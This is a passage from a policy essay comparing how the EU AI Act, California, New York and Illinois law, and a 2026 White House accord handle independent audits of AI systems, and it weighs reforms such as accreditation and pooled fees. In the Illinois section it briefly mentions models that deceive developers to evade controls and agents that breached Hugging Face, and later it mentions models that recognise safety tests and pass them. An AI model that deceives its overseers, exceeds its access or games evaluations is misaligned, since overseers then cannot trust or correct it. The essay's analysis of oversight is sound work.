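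| | EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | California and New York | Illinois, from 2028 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the rule applies? | The provider at first, though authorities can disagree | The law, through thresholds for computing power and revenue | The law, through similar thresholds | Each company, by signing |
| Who picks and pays the assessor? | The provider assesses itself | The developer assesses itself | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | The company |
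| What access does an outside assessor get? | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Not specified |
| Who rechecks the assessment? | National authorities, if they choose to | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | A committee of the company's board |
| What is published? | An entry in an EU database | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | The same, plus a summary and a redacted audit report | No publication duty reported |
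| What follows a bad result? | The provider must fix the system before selling it; authorities can fine violators | The attorney general can sue over violations | The same, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or biometric identification, and others because they are part of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

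For most of the listed uses, providers do this check themselves, according to *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)*, a guide from a compliance firm. The vendor of the hiring screener would therefore assess its own product. Biometric systems are the main exception. Their providers need a notified body, the kind of private certifier that inspected PIP, if official technical standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them. For AI in regulated products, the product's rules determine whether a notified body takes part. Providers can assess their own systems for judging loans and social benefits, although Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, incorrectly reports that these need an external assessment.

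A provider can also declare that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that checks whether job applications are complete might qualify. The screener wouldn't qualify, because the Act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping this registration duty, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the proposal failed.

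Registration in the EU database partly solves the problem of null compliance, which New York City's law didn't address. The database will show which providers claimed an exemption, so an authority could pick 50 of them at random and ask for their reasons. It won't show providers that ignored the rules and never registered.

Providers have more control over the other category. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system now counts as one only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software meant solely for convenience or better performance doesn't count. The change may spare many harmless systems from needless paperwork, but it also makes the provider's description of a system more important. Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as part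 of an existing system because a new function might have needed more certification work.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. The reasons for the delay included late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national conformity assessment systems. Because the rules do not yet apply, there is no record of how accurate these self-assessments are. Privacy labels on apps are a discouraging precedent, though national authorities will have more power over AI providers than anyone had over app developers under Apple's system of unverified labels.

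Every provider of a biometric system needs an outside assessor until the delayed standards are finished. After that, a provider that follows the standards fully can assess itself, so finishing them could reduce the number of outside assessments just as the rules begin to apply.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules and a code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance. Kahn reports that the code requires developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. Academics and small non-profits might otherwise struggle to pay for thousands of queries. But this testing isn't an audit, because it can't show whether a developer follows its own safety procedures. Kahn notes that the Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to audit how developers evaluate their models.

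### What the three states require

The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and New York also requires that the model cost more than $100 million in computing power. These thresholds leave much less room for argument than the definition of a covered tool in New York City's hiring law, but they could still miss a dangerous model that was trained cheaply.

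California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both rely on what developers report about themselves. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assess their models and disclose the results. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

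A short deadline is useful only if the law covers the right incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines them in its engrossed version, a late draft that may differ from the enacted law. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the bill defines such a risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's missing biological filters would probably not have qualified, since they led to no known harm. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face might have qualified, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI.

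*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as variations on the same template. The main addition in Illinois is an annual independent audit of each large frontier developer, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

Under Illinois's draft, the developer still pays its own auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the draft doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client or expressly prevent it from selling advice to that client, so the prospect of future business could still make an auditor lenient.

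The rules on access are stronger. The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. An auditor with that right could have seen that Anthropic's private estimate of AI-driven acceleration was just below two. But the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The draft also doesn't mention access to staff or live systems, which an auditor might need to find a missing filter.

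The audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous. The developer sets those thresholds and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer could change a threshold that its models were about to cross, and the auditor could still correctly report that it had complied.

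The audit may go further than the framework, because the section of the draft that auditors must check also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore have to consider whether the developer's claims are true. Incident reporting comes under a different section, so a literal reading of the draft would leave it out of the audit. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the enacted audit as covering the Act's obligations in general.

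Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe any material deviations from the law, the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The developer can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must say what kind of material it removed and why. In the draft, even the attorney general, who decides whether to sue, gets only the redacted version and so might not see the evidence behind a finding.

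A bad finding carries no automatic penalty, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the audit rule, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The fine is unlikely to deter a developer that would lose weeks of sales by delaying a model. A public finding could cost it more, through lost customers or lawsuits. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some documents confidential. Cooley sells such advice, but the warning is plausible, and a developer that follows it may show its auditor less.

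### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. The first is internal controls on what models can do and how they behave. An internal team checks that these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

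The board committee can order changes, so it could act as the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability. But its members belong to the company, and Mascellino mentions no duty to report to the public. The accord is also voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and thought that AI firms should police themselves.

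The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published several. By 31 December, each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

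The order of these deadlines could cause trouble because companies have to hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor might help write the standards during that month, but would then be judging controls it had helped design. The auditor's task is also unclear. In September the auditor was to assess whether the controls worked, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* calls for it to "monitor model safety". An auditor could meet the first description by reviewing procedures, but might read the second as a duty to test every new model.

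The accord also does not define who can do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A company could apparently also approach several auditors and hire the most accommodating one. OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators, so the deadline may change little for them.

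The accord's main advantage is speed, since it should put outside assessors into six companies one year before Illinois requires any audits. That could give evaluators useful practice. The accord's weak terms may also have made it easier to get six rivals to sign, and the signatories agreed that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. But if the companies publish nothing, outsiders won't learn whether the first audits were any good.

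### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. Illinois will already charge large frontier developers for the cost of running its law, and it could add audit fees to that charge. If eight developers each needed a $3 million audit every year, the fund would need $24 million a year, and an equal share would cost the smallest developer covered by the law 0.6% of its revenue. If the state charged in proportion to revenue, the smallest developers would pay less.

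Developers would object to showing their secrets to an auditor they didn't choose. The concern is serious because a leaked training method could be worth far more than the audit fee. A regulator could reduce the risk by vetting auditors' security and letting a developer reject an auditor for a specific reason, such as work for a rival. An unlimited right to reject auditors would restore the developer's influence over them.

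Kahn reports that few people combine the technical and governance skills that audits need, and that AI companies lure away many who do. Miles Brundage, who founded the non-profit AVERI to promote frontier AI audits, suggests teams that combine accountants, security testers, safety researchers and academics. Such teams would help, but randomly assigning auditors to developers works less well with only three qualified teams than with 30. The team best able to assess biological risks might be assigned to a developer whose main problem is cybersecurity.

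A flat fee also gives an auditor a reason to do as little work as possible. Gujarat addressed this by rechecking auditors' work and paying them for accuracy, but that is hard to copy while AI evaluators disagree about what to measure. Even if the regulator couldn't yet pay for accuracy, assigned auditors would still have less reason to please the developer.

### Accreditation

Under an accreditation system, an official body would decide who is qualified to audit. Desai argues for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of auditors' work. She is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain business if companies had to use accredited firms. Her criticism of the accord's vague terms is still sound, but her financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence that accredited auditors are more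 accurate.

States have begun to build such systems. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 asks a state agency to convene groups that will develop standards for them. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation and gave evidence in support of such measures, describes them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

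The coalition compares AI auditors with accounting firms, which put their reputations at risk when they approve a company's accounts, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after Enron. But the PCAOB still found deficiencies in many audits by the surviving firms, which had seen Andersen collapse. Official approval doesn't guarantee a reliable audit either, since Gujarat's auditors held certificates and TÜV Rheinland had official status when it inspected PIP. Accreditation is probably most useful because auditors fear losing it, which requires somebody to check their work and punish bad auditors.

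Requiring auditors to register could also exclude useful critics. According to the coalition, AB 1405 prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting an AI audit. If courts read "audit" broadly, a journalist who tests a hiring tool by sending it matched applications might need to register first. The definition should cover only audits that a developer commissions or a law requires. Fees and paperwork could keep out small research groups, leaving fewer auditors and higher prices.

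Settling the standards too early is also a risk. Evaluators don't agree on how to test whether a model would undermine human control, and a standard written now might require a test that later models can recognise and pass. Desai mentions an arrangement that combines SOC 2 reports on a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Frequent retesting makes the results less likely to go out of date, but it won't correct a poor test. Regulators could safely set the rules on independence, access and disclosure first, since these depend less on how AI develops, and leave the choice of tests open for longer.

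### An inspector of auditors

An inspector of AI audits, similar to the PCAOB, could examine auditors' files and repeat some of their tests. Evidence from the PCAOB's earlier years is fairly encouraging. The inspector could also compare how different auditors treat the same risk, which no single developer's board can do.

Illinois has made it harder to check an auditor's work by letting developers restrict what auditors copy and take away. If an auditor leaves with only a signed conclusion, an inspector can't tell whether she read 50 documents or 5,000. The state could require developers to keep the auditor's complete working papers under seal on their premises, where an inspector could read them. Developers already have to keep an unredacted copy of the final report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

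Inspection would cost money and draw on the same small group of experts. With perhaps eight large developers, an agency that inspected a random fifth of their audits would examine one or two a year, too few to learn much about any auditor. It might have to inspect them all, and each inspection would give more people access to sensitive information. The agency could also lose its independence, a worry that recent changes at the PCAOB have already raised. Political pressure would be easier to notice if the agency published its reasons for making or withdrawing each finding.

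### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers who test products without permission don't depend on the developer for their next contract, but they risk being sued or losing their accounts. A law could protect researchers who test in good faith, avoid private data and, before publishing, give the developer time to fix dangerous flaws.

The Illinois draft protects whistleblowers only if they are employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. That doesn't seem to include independent researchers, and it is unclear whether an auditor's staff would qualify. An auditor who signed a confidentiality agreement and then found that the developer had redacted something important might therefore hesitate to tell the attorney general. A right to report serious concerns to officials would solve this without letting auditors publish trade secrets.

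The main objection is that attackers can pose as researchers. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon would send many of the same requests as a person testing the filters. A developer must be able to block such requests immediately, so a law can't give everyone unlimited access to the most dangerous abilities. It could protect ordinary tests, such as measuring a hiring tool's bias, and require registration for hazardous ones. Registration would make it harder to test a product without the developer's knowledge, so it should apply to as few kinds of tests as possible.

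### Liability for false statements

Illinois will punish developers for materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the claim in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This gives developers a reason to check their claims. Suppose, though, that delaying a model would cost a developer $20 million and the state has a 10% chance of proving that a safety claim was false. The expected fine for a first violation is at most $100,000. The fine itself would have to exceed $200 million to make lying unprofitable. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer for large companies, because its fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover.

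Heavy fines could also make developers' claims vaguer. "Our filters check every conversation" is much more useful than "we take biological risks seriously," but it is also easier to disprove. The laws partly prevent such vagueness by requiring developers to publish summaries of their assessments. The good-faith exception protects honest mistakes, but a developer may be less likely to be fined if it never looked for the problem. If the Illinois draft had applied to Anthropic's February report, the dispute would probably have been about whether it was reasonable for Anthropic to overlook the platforms without filters.

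The draft's penalties apply to developers but not to auditors who give a false pass. Auditors may still be liable under other laws, but the PIP case suggests that such claims can take more than a decade. A state could add a penalty for auditors who knowingly or carelessly approve false statements. A penalty large enough to deter them might be more than a small auditing firm could pay, and it might discourage qualified people from becoming auditors.

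Compulsory insurance would address the first problem, and insurers might then check the auditors they covered. Brundage also expects insurers to demand audits before they cover AI developers or businesses that rely on AI. One insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI. An insurer that pays for harm has more reason to want an accurate audit than a developer that only needs to pass. But this applies only to losses up to the policy limit. The insurer might look closely at a hiring tool that could lead to a $5 million discrimination claim. If a frontier model caused $50 billion of damage under a policy limited to $1 billion, the insurer would lose only $1 billion, so it would have too little reason to pay for the checks such a risk needs.
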